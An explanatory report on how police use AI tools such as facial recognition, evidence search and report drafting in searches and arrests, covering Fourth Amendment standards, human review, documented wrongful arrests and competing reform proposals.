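# Police use of AI in search warrants and arrests: human control and safeguards

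## How police decide on searches and arrests, and where AI enters

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) at several points in a criminal investigation. Some programs compare a face on video with a photo database, and some cameras alert officers when a wanted person seems to walk past. Other tools search recordings and case files, draft police reports, or estimate where crime is likely. Police chiefs, vendors and lawmakers mostly agree that a person, not a program, should make the final decision about who goes to jail or whose home the police search. How much protection this gives depends on what that person knows, how long they have to decide, and how much evidence the law requires at that point.

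### The legal standards

In the United States, the standards come from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, including arrests. To stop someone briefly on the street, an officer needs *reasonable suspicion*, which means specific facts that point to criminal activity, not just a hunch. That standard dates from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). An arrest or a search warrant requires *probable cause*, a higher standard. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court described probable cause for an arrest as facts that would lead a prudent person to believe that the suspect had committed an offence. For a search, the Court asked in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) whether there is "a fair probability" that evidence will be found in a particular place.

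Neither formula contains a number, and the bar is well below proof of guilt. The Court said in *Gerstein* that even the civil standard of "more likely than not" demands a finer weighing of conflicting evidence than probable cause does. So an officer who has probable cause can lawfully arrest an innocent person.

To get a warrant, an officer swears an *affidavit*, a written statement of facts, and submits it to a *magistrate*, the judge or judicial officer who decides whether to issue the warrant. The affidavit must describe the place and the things or person the police are seeking. It must also give supporting facts, because an officer's belief that the suspect is guilty is not enough. The magistrate must be independent of police and prosecutors so that someone outside the investigation judges whether the facts point to the suspect.

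The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Illinois v. Gates* shows how a magistrate weighs a tip of unknown quality. Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of dealing in drugs. The letter gave almost no indication of whether its author was honest or how the author had got the information, and the Court held that a magistrate needed something more. The police had supplied this by watching the couple make much of the odd journey to Florida that the letter predicted. The Court told magistrates to look at all the circumstances together and make a practical, common-sense decision.

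Many arrests involve no warrant. Outside the suspect's home, an officer who has probable cause can usually arrest without one, because the Court thought that requiring prior approval for every arrest would be an intolerable handicap for the police. *Gerstein* concerned a Florida system in which a person charged by a prosecutor could be jailed for a month or more before a judge considered whether there was probable cause. The Court held that the prosecutor's opinion was not enough, and that a judge must find probable cause before or promptly after arrest if the person is to be held for an extended period.

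In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a probable cause hearing after a warrantless arrest is generally prompt enough if it takes place within 48 hours. After that, the government has to prove that an emergency or other extraordinary circumstance caused the delay, and a weekend doesn't count as one. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought 24 hours was enough and objected to keeping an "utterly innocent person" in jail for two days for administrative convenience. Even within the 48 hours, the majority ruled, police may not delay the hearing to gather evidence that would justify the arrest. This limit matters for AI because it bars police from arresting someone on a weak computer match and using the two days to find evidence that supports it.

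The judge's review is also limited. The judge may decide on written statements and hearsay, with no defence lawyer or cross-examination, and need not hear from the suspect, who would know if the police had the wrong person.

In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows a constable to arrest without a warrant on reasonable grounds to suspect that a person has committed an offence. The constable must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary, for example to allow a prompt and effective investigation or to stop the person from disappearing. US law has no general equivalent of this necessity test. However, in England and Wales a police custody officer is the first to review the detention, and the police can hold someone without charge for up to 36 hours before they need a court's approval.

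### A shop theft, from video to arrest

Suppose a man in a grey jacket walks out of a hardware store with two cordless drills under his arm. The camera over the door records his face from above for three seconds. The manager gives the video to a detective, who doesn't know the man's name.

The detective has to decide whom to suspect. Without software, she would show a still to the staff and to patrol officers, and might well not identify anyone. With a *retrospective face search*, she can compare the still with a database of photographs and get a list of similar faces. The New York City Police Department's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes the steps in detail. The detective submits the still with a case number. A trained investigator uses the software to compare it with photographs from arrests and parole records, which produces a pool of candidates. The investigator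 compares each candidate with the still by eye (ears, nose, hairline, scars, tattoos), a colleague reviews the choice, and a supervisor approves it or sends it back. The detective then receives a report, which in this example names Daniel Marsh.

Systems of this kind usually rank faces by a *similarity score*, which measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. If the thief has never been arrested in New York, his picture isn't in the database, but the software may still find people who look like him. Each would be a *false match*, a result that links an image to the wrong person. Some known wrongful arrests began with a false match.

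Under the NYPD's policy, the AI match to Marsh is at this stage an *investigative lead*, information police can use to decide where to look next but that does not by itself justify an arrest or a search. The detective needs *corroboration*, meaning evidence linking Marsh to the theft that she obtained independently of the AI result. Examples would be a car registered to him on the store's parking camera, or an online advertisement in his name for two drills with the right serial numbers. The NYPD's second investigator and supervisor may well catch a bad match, but their agreement would not be corroboration because they looked at the same two pictures.

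Prediction software also affects suspicion, though less directly. *AI and Law Enforcement*, a briefing from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), describes models that use past arrests, crime locations and types of charge to estimate where crime is likely. Such an estimate might explain why a patrol car was near a store on a particular evening, but it doesn't identify a suspect.

Next the detective must decide what to swear to in her affidavit for a warrant to search Marsh's flat for the drills. Two more kinds of AI can supply information for it. Evidence-search tools go through material that no detective has time to review and return the clips, passages or connections that seem relevant. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reports that police now use AI to sort body-camera footage, surveillance video, jail calls, social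 media and case files, among other material. In Cape May County, New Jersey, police used AI to look for missed clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). In the drill case, the detective might use such a tool to search footage from every camera on the street for a grey jacket.

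Drafting tools turn the audio from an officer's body camera, sometimes with dispatch records, into a written narrative for the officer to edit and sign. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) found departments from California to Hawaii trying them. If a patrol officer used such a tool to write up an interview with the store manager, the detective may be quoting the tool's wording when she quotes the report. She still chooses what goes into the affidavit. She can write that "facial recognition identified Daniel Marsh", or she can write that a search of a poor image produced several candidates, that an investigator picked Marsh, and that a parking camera recorded his car outside ten minutes before the theft. The judge would have very different questions to decide depending on which version she wrote, and a misleading affidavit can have legal consequences.

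The magistrate then decides whether to sign the warrant, based on whether there is a fair probability that the drills are in Marsh's flat. AI can shape this decision even if he uses none himself, because the detective's affidavit includes the outputs of the face search, the evidence search and perhaps the drafting tool. If the affidavit mentions the car and candidly describes the face search, he has something to weigh. If it says only that the software identified Marsh, he is in roughly the position the Illinois magistrate would have been in with the anonymous letter alone, except that a computer match may look much more authoritative than an unsigned letter.

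He signs the warrant. The officers search the flat and find a grey jacket but no drills. Marsh comes up the street as they are leaving, and they have to decide whether to arrest him. The warrant allowed them to search the flat but did not order them to arrest anybody. Grey jackets are common and the officers did not find the drills, so they have to ask whether everything they know still amounts to probable cause.

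Police can use *live facial recognition* at this point. Some British forces do, while the NYPD states that it does not use facial recognition in real time. Suppose that Marsh had not come home, that the detective had obtained a warrant for his arrest, and that the police had put his photograph on a watchlist. Live systems compare the faces of people passing a camera with those on the watchlist and send an alert when two are similar enough. The officer who receives the alert has perhaps half a minute to work out whether the man walking towards her is Marsh, though she doesn't have to work out whether Marsh stole the drills.

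### How common the tools are

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the American agencies that use AI in these ways. There are nearly 18,000 state and local agencies, and 93% of them have fewer than 100 officers, so the large departments that make the news are not representative. Probably the most useful general figure for 2026 comes from *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026) by the National Policing Institute, a research organisation that works with police. Of the 217 people the institute polled at a conference on police accreditation, 38% said their agency was using AI, 32% said it was testing or evaluating tools, and 20% said it was not using any. *Artificial intelligence has arrived*, published by the trade site Police1, reports a 2026 survey of 758 of the site's readers, in which 23% had AI built into their work and another 40% were experimenting with it.

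Neither group is a random sample, and "using AI" is a very loose category. Some people at the conference meant help with emails and press releases, which is unrelated to arrests.

Figures for particular tools can be much lower. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services surveyed the state's local and campus police for *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), and 3 of the 154 departments with usable answers said they had used facial recognition in 2023 or 2024. The answers are self-reported, but the 82% response rate makes this survey better than either of the national ones for the narrow question it asked. Lack of money was the most common reason departments gave for not having looked into facial recognition. In Detroit, where three misidentifications led to lawsuits, police ran nine face searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according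 to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

A large minority of agencies appear to have some AI, but far fewer may be using it to decide whom to suspect. The Perpetual Line-Up, a 2016 report from Georgetown University's law school, estimated that about a quarter of state and local agencies could run or request a face search, or could get that ability by asking. As for AI drafting tools, Mark43, whose software serves more than 300 public safety agencies, told reporters in 2026 that dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating its AI features.

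### Approving an output and judging it

In principle, three people in the facial recognition unit, a detective, a magistrate and an arresting officer all protect Marsh from being wrongly jailed. But their judgments are not independent. The detective starts from the unit's report, the magistrate reads what the detective wrote, and the arresting officer may be reassured by the magistrate's signature. A false match can therefore lead to Marsh's arrest without anyone being reckless, provided each person assumes that someone earlier checked it.

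A detective who opens the match report, sees two men with similar jaws and clicks "accept" has approved an AI output. To judge it, she would need the original still as well as the cropped one, the other candidates, and an idea of how often searches on images this poor go wrong. She would also need an afternoon to find out where Marsh was on the evening of the theft, and the freedom to drop him as a suspect without getting into trouble. *Human control*, in the sense that matters, means that a named person has the information, time and authority to reject an AI output and answers for the decision.

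Butler (2026), in *Pattern, proof & rights*, reported on a webinar about AI in criminal cases at which Bob Rhodes, the technology chief of a Thomson Reuters company, said that a human should always be "in the loop" to verify what the systems produce. Hardly anyone in policing would disagree with this common formula, but it is vague about what verification requires. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) is more demanding. It treats human review as a design problem, in which an agency has to decide where in the work the review happens, who is responsible when the output is wrong, and how reviewers record what they did. Otherwise, the institute argues, people get used to the outputs and review them less carefully.

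Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects police to ask an AI system for the most likely suspect and then "work backwards" to see whether the answer is right, and that order worries him. Detectives have always had tips, which also offer an answer before the evidence. Unlike a list of similar faces, though, a tipster can be questioned about how he knows.

People who work from a machine's answer may show what psychologists call *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Suppose Marsh has a tattoo on his neck and the man in the video doesn't seem to. A detective who hasn't been given a name might record the apparent lack of a tattoo as a distinguishing feature, but one who has already read "possible match: Daniel Marsh" might put it down to the lighting. The second detective has still compared the two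 men, and she may sincerely believe that she has checked the match.

The institute's own evidence that human review weakens over time is an anecdote. Its brief came out of a meeting with leaders from 13 agencies, which Microsoft co-hosted and partly funded. One participant described tools whose outputs people had come to accept without scrutiny, though nobody had decided to stop checking them.

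## Three views on keeping the decision human

People who worry that officers will stop checking a tool's results have proposed three remedies: train officers and trust them, impose outside conditions that no officer can waive, or take the tool away. Some people support more than one, depending on the tool or on what they think is achievable. Most of the debate is about facial recognition, because the best-documented wrongful arrests began with face searches.

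### AI finds the lead and an officer decides

Police leaders and vendors mostly take the first position. Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief of police in Miami, argued for it before a US Senate subcommittee in *Prepared Remarks* (2024). He said Miami police solved 68% of murders and 58% of violent crimes in 2023, up from just under 45% and less than 38% for most of his career. He credited technology as well as his officers and the trust of residents. He cited a Florida International University study in which detectives were 66% more likely to solve a violent crime when they used at least one such tool than in similar cases where they used none.

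The tools he had in mind included gunshot detectors, public cameras and licence plate readers, so it is hard to tell how much facial recognition contributed. Miami also had 31 murders in 2023, down from 69 in 2004, and detectives with fewer murders to investigate can spend longer on each.

But police do need help solving crimes. At the same hearing, Senator Cory Booker called the national rate of solved murders, around 50%, "astonishingly low", according to Biometric Update's *US Senators seek balance between facial recognition benefits, risks for investigations*. Aguilar said that when a resident phones in the name of a shooter and the police find nothing to support it, the case goes cold, and after a while people stop reporting gunfire.

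Under Miami's policy, a face match has the same standing as that phone call, and detectives must corroborate it with physical, testimonial or circumstantial evidence. The department also tells defence lawyers when it has used facial recognition, and it bars searches using sketches or substantially altered photographs. But Miami doesn't use facial recognition only for murders. Reason (2024) reviewed a case in which officers ran a face search on a homeless man who wouldn't give his name, then arrested him. Prosecutors dropped the case because the officer had lacked probable cause.

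The British government makes a similar argument. The Home Office's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) states that the technology "is not automated decision making", because officers and trained operators always decide what to do with a suggested match. It gives persuasive examples. South Wales Police used a face search to arrest a man within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. Another man admitted to burgling 79 properties after a search identified him. Live cameras helped police find a missing 14-year-old girl they thought was at risk of sexual exploitation. But the Home Office chose these cases, and they can't show how often a search failed or pointed to the wrong person. The Home Office wants new laws so that forces can use the technology "with greater confidence and more often", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition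 policing*.

The tools also save time. Robert Swanson, the police chief of Middleburg Heights, Ohio, said in News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* that work that once took weeks or months now takes minutes. "It's not evidence," he said of a match. "It's just to give us direction." Police in his suburb of 15,000 ran 1,377 searches in 2025, mostly to investigate thefts.

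If police gave up the software, they would still have no reliable way to identify strangers. They would go back to relying on witnesses, and even Nathan Freed Wessler (2024), a firm opponent of police facial recognition, accepts in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that photo line-ups carry a high risk of misidentification. Don Erickson and Dan Merkle claim in *Facial recognition is solving crimes* that software compares faces far more accurately than people do, and that software and a human reviewer together are more accurate than either alone. Both have an interest in this, as Erickson runs the Security Industry Association, a trade body, and Merkle advises a facial recognition company. The US government test results they quote, nearly all above 98%, are for software working by itself, not for a detective using it on a blurred still.

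Finally, an officer, unlike a program, can be made to answer for a decision. A defence lawyer can ask a detective under oath why she believed a match. "The software does not testify," Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told police executives at a 2026 conference. According to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, he was warning them about AI-drafted reports, but his point also explains much of this view's appeal. Aguilar (2024) wrote in *Questions for the Record* that technology companies haven't sworn to balance public safety against civil liberties, so the police have to do it.

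Police who know that a face match alone is not probable cause still make arrests on little more than a match. T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, Florida, told a local station that if someone brought him a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office." Yet Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes two wrongful arrests that followed face searches by his own office. In one of them, the suspect, Jalil Richardson, lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed that he was at work when the crime took place. Besides the face search, the only step Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail. The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume facial recognition had been the deciding factor.

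Defenders of this view answer that these cases are bad police work, a problem that predates the software. Erickson and Merkle examined the seven wrongful arrests reported at the time and blamed each on how officers established probable cause. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, interprets the Jacksonville cases the same way. The police chief of Fargo, North Dakota, gave a similar explanation after his officers arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, over a bank fraud. She spent months in jail before her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time. The chief said "maybe it's a lack of knowledge", or an oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*. He then limited face searches to the investigation division and ordered training and monthly reports.

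This argument has some merit. A call to Richardson's employer might well have cleared him, and no algorithm stopped anyone from making it. But this view relies on the officer as the safeguard, so attributing the failure to the officer is not very reassuring.

More training may not help if forces don't consult the people they have trained. In Britain, Thames Valley Police has about 40 "super-recognisers", people with an unusual ability to remember faces. Their trainer, Neville, says in the New Statesman (2026) that the force consulted none of them before it arrested Choudhury over CCTV footage of someone else, in a city Choudhury says he has never visited. Neville blames laziness and an unwillingness to question technology. He makes his living from super-recognisers, but it is fair to ask why a force would train them and then not use them.

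This view would be much weaker if trained officers with enough time still let false matches through about as often as untrained ones, or if forces that had followed their own procedures made a run of wrongful arrests. New York may be an early warning. The NYPD has one of the more elaborate review procedures, yet in April 2025 its officers arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2, for an offence by a man who Williams says was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

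### Conditions that an officer can't waive

People who hold the second view would let police keep many of these tools, but they don't accept an officer's signature as proof that anyone has checked. They want corroboration before an arrest, disclosure to the judge and the defence, audits, and sometimes independent approval in advance.

They disagree with Miami about what counts as corroboration. In an interview with Officer Magazine (2023), Aguilar described a case in which a picture from Instagram produced a match and a real name. Detectives put the man in a photo line-up, showed it to the eyewitness, and had him in custody within 24 hours. Since the picture came from a particular account, detectives may already have had some reason to suspect its owner. Under Miami's policy, the witness's choice would count as testimonial evidence.

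The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues in its lawsuit over the other Jacksonville arrest that a line-up of this kind is tainted from the start. The software picks a man out of millions because he looks like the offender. Police then fill the rest of the line-up with people who look like him rather than like the offender. Even if he is innocent, he is likely to be the closest match in the line-up, so a witness who picks him mostly confirms that the software found someone who looks like the offender.

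Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, a 2026 opinion piece, proposes testing this by removing the algorithm's suggestion and seeing what reliable evidence is left. In the drill theft, the parking camera's footage of Marsh's car passes this test, because the camera would have recorded the car anyway. The store manager's identification of Marsh in a line-up is much weaker evidence, since Marsh is in the line-up only because of the match.

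The most thorough case against relying on human review is *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) by Ben Green, a legal scholar of algorithms at the University of Michigan. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and sorted them by what they require of the human. Twenty restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by having somebody click a button. Fourteen emphasise that the human keeps discretion. Seven require "meaningful" review without defining it precisely, but they suggest that the reviewer should be able to overrule the system, understand it, and weigh the other evidence.

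Green then contrasts this with research on how people work with algorithms. Being able to overrule a system helps only if people do so when it is wrong, and in most of the studies he cites they overruled it at the wrong times. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. He thinks the job is inherently difficult, because an agency buys a system that outperforms its staff at some task and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

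Green also concludes that a promise of human review reassures legislators and the public, so an agency can adopt a tool that they might otherwise have refused. If the tool then contributes to a disaster, the agency can blame the human reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

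The Home Office factsheet contains a good example of what worries Green. Independent tests found that the face search on Britain's Police National Database was, in limited circumstances, more likely to return wrong faces from some demographic groups. The Home Office says the police are confident that training and visual checks protect the public from this bias, which means relying on human review instead of fixing the tool. But the Home Office has also bought another algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the checks work. The inspection is close to what Green recommends, but he would want the answer before police used the tool.

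*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) had already named this pattern of blame. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The blame protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, when a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in one crucial tank. The operators had inferred the level from another tank, got it wrong, and shut off the emergency pumps.

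Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilots a specified time to take over. That left the pilots as the only part of the system that could officially fail, although research had shown that people are bad at taking control suddenly in an emergency.

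Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and doesn't claim that every automated system produces a crumple zone. Her idea fits some officers better than others. Unlike a detective who could have phoned the suspect's employer, a patrol officer who arrests a man on a colleague's report, without seeing the other candidates or the original image, is a bit like the operators at Three Mile Island. In a wrongful arrest, the person harmed most is usually the one in jail, who had no role in operating the system.

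Vendors can design a product so that officers are responsible for catching its mistakes. The ACLU examined Policy Chat, a tool from the police technology company Axon that answers officers' questions about their department's rules. Axon promises "instant answers" but tells officers to always check the official policy. An officer with time to check would have little need for the tool, and an officer who doesn't check is responsible for any mistake.

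Supporters of the first view have a good reply to Green, at least about leads. He criticises *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. Green calls this circular because there is no reason to have a score that can't change the outcome. His objection doesn't apply to a police lead, which can change where the detective looks and then play no part in the evidence. She has to find out whether Marsh was at the store, which is ordinary detective work, rather than judge whether the algorithm is right about two faces, which people may well be bad at.

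That reply seems right, but it helps only if someone makes sure she does the ordinary work, which is a reason for a binding rule on corroboration. Green accepts that better design might improve human review, for instance by asking people to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. His main remedy is to shift the burden of proof to the agency. It would have to publish evidence that a tool and its human checks work together, and an elected body or the public would have to approve it, much as Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires for surveillance technology. For police facial recognition, he wants a ban.

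Support for outside limits crosses the usual political lines. In *AI-Generated Police Reports*, written for Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of reform-minded elected prosecutors, Christina Green (2025) argues that officers have to reconstruct an event to write a report, but might not do so when they approve a draft. She also explains why prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse AI-drafted reports, even though they concede that some departments are extremely short of staff. Right on Crime, a conservative group, calls AI "immensely valuable" to police and guardrails "essential". It points to two Florida bills from 2026 that would have required police to have an independent reason to suspect someone identified by a face match before putting that person in a line-up. Despite support for limits across the political spectrum, neither bill got a hearing.

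In *Facial Recognition*, Liberty wants the British government to halt the technology's rollout and pass a law that requires independent sign-off for live use and sets a short list of permitted purposes.

Even police chiefs and vendors endorse some of the same measures. In 2021, American big-city police chiefs recommended a second examiner and disclosure to the defence, Biometric Update reported. Erickson and Merkle recommend both too. The remaining dispute is often over whether there are any consequences for the case or the detective when the detective ignores these measures.

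Critics who want a ban doubt that outside limits will work. Disclosure rules depend on police to comply, and Right on Crime describes a case in which the Orlando police at first denied using facial recognition to arrest Beau Burgess, whose time card showed he was at work 70 miles away. Supporters of outside limits can answer that the truth came out after a local news outlet asked for the body-camera footage and the department investigated. Audits are supposed to work in roughly this way, though preferably without depending on a reporter's interest.

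The second view would be much weaker if places with binding rules on corroboration and disclosure had as many wrongful arrests per search as places that only warn their officers. It would also be weaker if officers caught nearly every false match without such rules, since the paperwork would then bring very little benefit.

### Banning the tool

Almost everyone would ban some police uses of facial recognition. Miami doesn't use live facial recognition, and its policy forbids searches on people taking part in constitutionally protected activities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants to go much further. Writing for the EFF in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) argues that police "cannot be trusted" with the technology and that it is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate. Adam Schwartz, the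 group's privacy litigation director, called it "simply too dangerous for law enforcement to be using at all". More than 20 American jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Pittsburgh, bar their police from using it.

The first argument here is that the errors are grave and the safeguards fail. The second, which Green also makes, is that the technology would threaten liberty even if it never made a mistake, because it lets the state identify anyone from a picture. Green adds that better human review makes it harder to argue against using the tool at all.

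Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, gives the fullest version of the argument from error. Almost every department and vendor warns that a match is only a lead. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls it "a strong clue, and nothing more". Wessler argues that police have had this warning for years and it hasn't worked. A law enforcement agency in Louisiana signed a contract acknowledging that its officers must do further research on any match. Officers then got an arrest warrant based on a match alone for Randal Quran Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana. He spent nearly a week in jail. Wessler lists trust in computers, poor training and pressure to close cases among the possible reasons the warnings fail, but doesn't claim to know the cause.

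The ACLU's demands depend on the tool and on whether it is advocating policy or litigating. Wessler wants police access to facial recognition "strictly curtailed" and says the best way to do that is "through strong bans". The ACLU accepted less in court when it represented Robert Williams against Detroit. The 2024 settlement let police keep using the technology on conditions, including that they have independent evidence before seeking a warrant. On Axon's Policy Chat, the ACLU asks only for close scrutiny. The ACLU therefore belongs with the prohibitionists on face searches as a matter of policy, but presses for binding safeguards where police still run them.

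This is consistent, but it lets a department point to the settlement as evidence that safeguards are enough. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers has tried to prevent its own demands from being used that way. Its *Resolution on Facial Recognition Technology* demands, among other things, that companies open their source code to the defence, but adds that nobody should read these demands as principles for implementing the technology.

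The obvious objection to a ban on face searches is that police would lose a way to catch criminals. Without these searches, the man who burgled 79 properties might have burgled more. Defenders of the technology can also argue that errors are rare, because the ACLU has counted 15 wrongful arrests since 2019, while a single Ohio suburb ran well over a thousand searches in one year.

Supporters of a ban reply that the 15 wrongful arrests are only the ones that came to light. An arrested person first has to find out that police used facial recognition, and Burgess's case shows that this may not be easy. Supporters also point to the harm a single error can do. Richardson told reporters that he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. Both points are fair, but it is very hard to say whether the benefits outweigh the harms without knowing how many wrongful arrests stay hidden,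 or how many of the solved crimes police would have solved anyway.

City bans also have a practical weakness, because officers can still receive matches from other agencies. The Fargo police had no facial recognition system of their own. The match to Lipps came from the neighbouring force in West Fargo, and Fargo's chief says his department didn't know how West Fargo had got it. In Cuyahoga County, Ohio, a shared intelligence centre ran 975 searches for 158 police agencies in less than six months. A city that stops its officers from running searches therefore also has to decide whether they may act on matches from elsewhere.

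The EFF claims that facial recognition is dangerous even when it is accurate, so fewer errors wouldn't answer that claim. Evidence against it would have to be about surveillance, such as a long record of police using the technology without tracking protesters or scaring people away from lawful gatherings. The argument based on errors is easier to test. It would weaken if a department under strict rules ran many face searches for years without a wrongful arrest. Detroit is the natural place to look, but its police now run too few searches to tell. According to Biometric Update, only one search there in 2025 produced a lead.

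## The case for treating statistical predictions as grounds for suspicion

Some legal scholars and statisticians argue that if a model has a better record than an officer, a judge should be able to count its output towards reasonable suspicion, or even probable cause. They point out that an officer who stops a man because he looks nervous is also making a prediction, and usually nobody has tested how often that officer is right. Most people in this debate, whether they would train officers, bind them with rules or take the tool away, think an AI output shouldn't count as evidence against anyone.

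### Five million stops in New York

New York's police stop records gave researchers an unusually good way to check officers' hunches. During Michael Bloomberg's 12 years as mayor, officers recorded just over 5 million stops. In many of them, they also frisked the person, patting down the outer clothing for weapons. The New York Civil Liberties Union, the ACLU's state affiliate, calculated that frisks turned up a weapon 2% of the time, and that between 2003 and 2013 police made 593 stops for every gun they recovered (NYCLU 2019).

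Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, estimated how likely each stop was to succeed, given what the officer could have known beforehand. Of 2.9 million stops from 2008 to 2012, they used the roughly 760,000 in which the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Success is easy to judge in these cases because officers had to record on a form whether they found a weapon. Officers also recorded the time and place, the person's age, sex, race and build, and the reasons for the stop, such as "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements".

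The researchers used about 300,000 stops from 2009 and 2010 to fit a logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. One of its inputs was the share of nearby stops that had produced a weapon the year before. They then tested the model on about 290,000 stops from 2011 and 2012. Given one stop that produced a weapon and one that didn't, the model ranked the stop that produced a weapon higher 83% of the time. Its estimated probabilities were also about right. For example, roughly 5% of the stops with an estimated 5% chance of producing a weapon did produce one. A later model of New York frisks, in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), used a different method and scored 79% on the same measure.

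Officers found a weapon in only 3% of the 2011 and 2012 stops. In 43% of all the stops, the estimated chance of finding one was below 1%. These low-chance stops made up 49% of the stops of black people, 34% of the stops of Hispanic people and 19% of the stops of white people. Much of the gap arose because police stopped people on less evidence in certain places, especially public housing. But when the researchers took the stops of black people and changed only the person's race in the model, the estimated chance of finding a weapon rose from 2.5% to 3.8%. That suggests officers also stopped black people on less evidence than white people in the same situation.

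If officers had made only the 6% of stops that the model ranked highest, they would still have found half the weapons. With 58% of the stops, they would have found 90%. Goel and his colleagues also worked out a scoring rule that officers can use without a computer. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge, one for the sights and sounds of criminal activity, and none for "furtive movements". An officer adds up the points and makes the stop only if the total reaches a threshold for that area. This rule finds half the weapons with 8% of the stops.

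These results are impressive, but they support a narrower claim than the one about evidence. The model learned only from people whom officers had already decided to stop, so its accuracy for other pedestrians is unknown. The researchers therefore proposed that an officer first pick someone out in the usual way and then check the score, which could rule out a stop but not prompt one. *Combatting Police Discrimination* argues more broadly for using data to hold police accountable.

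Police can also achieve some of the gain without a model. After court rulings against the policy and the election of a mayor who opposed it, officers made 88% fewer weapon stops in the last four months of 2013 than in the same months of 2012. The share of stops that found a weapon rose from 3% to 11%. Goel and colleagues estimated that the share would have reached 17% if officers had made the same number of stops but followed the model. So officers achieved more than half of the possible improvement just by being more selective.

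Also, most of the weapons were knives, and the estimated chance of finding a gun was below 1% in 95% of stops. The data come from forms that officers filled in afterwards, sometimes with stock phrases. An officer may have noticed something he didn't record, in which case the stop was better justified than it appears. The researchers reply that the law requires officers to be able to state their reasons, so reasons they can't write down shouldn't count in their favor. That is a good legal argument, but it doesn't make the forms accurate.

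### Hits and hassle

The law professor Jane Bambauer makes the most developed legal argument for this view in *Hassle*. Courts say that suspicion must be *individualised*, meaning that it must concern a particular person rather than a group they belong to. Bambauer thinks this distinction is mostly an illusion. An officer who follows a weaving car, for example, is relying on a generalisation about weaving cars, and adding more details only makes the generalisation narrower.

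The Supreme Court accepted a rough statistical claim of this kind in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), when it held that being in a "high-crime area" can count towards reasonable suspicion. It gave no guidance on what the phrase means. Grunwald and Fagan, in *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, examined over two million New York stops and concluded that the Court may have decided the case wrongly. Bambauer's side can argue that courts should use good statistics if they are going to use statistics anyway.

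Bambauer tests the idea of individualised suspicion with a puzzle. A sound study finds illegal drugs in 60% of the dorm rooms at Harvard, and an officer asks for a warrant to search them all. She mentions a rough estimate that probable cause requires about a one-in-three chance, which 60% easily exceeds, yet any judge would refuse the warrant. The usual explanation is that the study provides no evidence about any particular student. Bambauer's explanation is that about 2,400 of the 6,000 students would have their rooms searched when there were no drugs to find.

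She therefore separates the *hit rate*, the probability that a search finds evidence, from the *hassle rate*, the probability that an innocent person in the relevant population gets searched. In the Harvard case, the hit rate is 60%, which is good, but the hassle rate is 100%, which is intolerable. For a rare crime like murder, a high hit rate automatically keeps the hassle rate low, because police will run out of plausible suspects. For common crimes it doesn't, so courts need to limit both.

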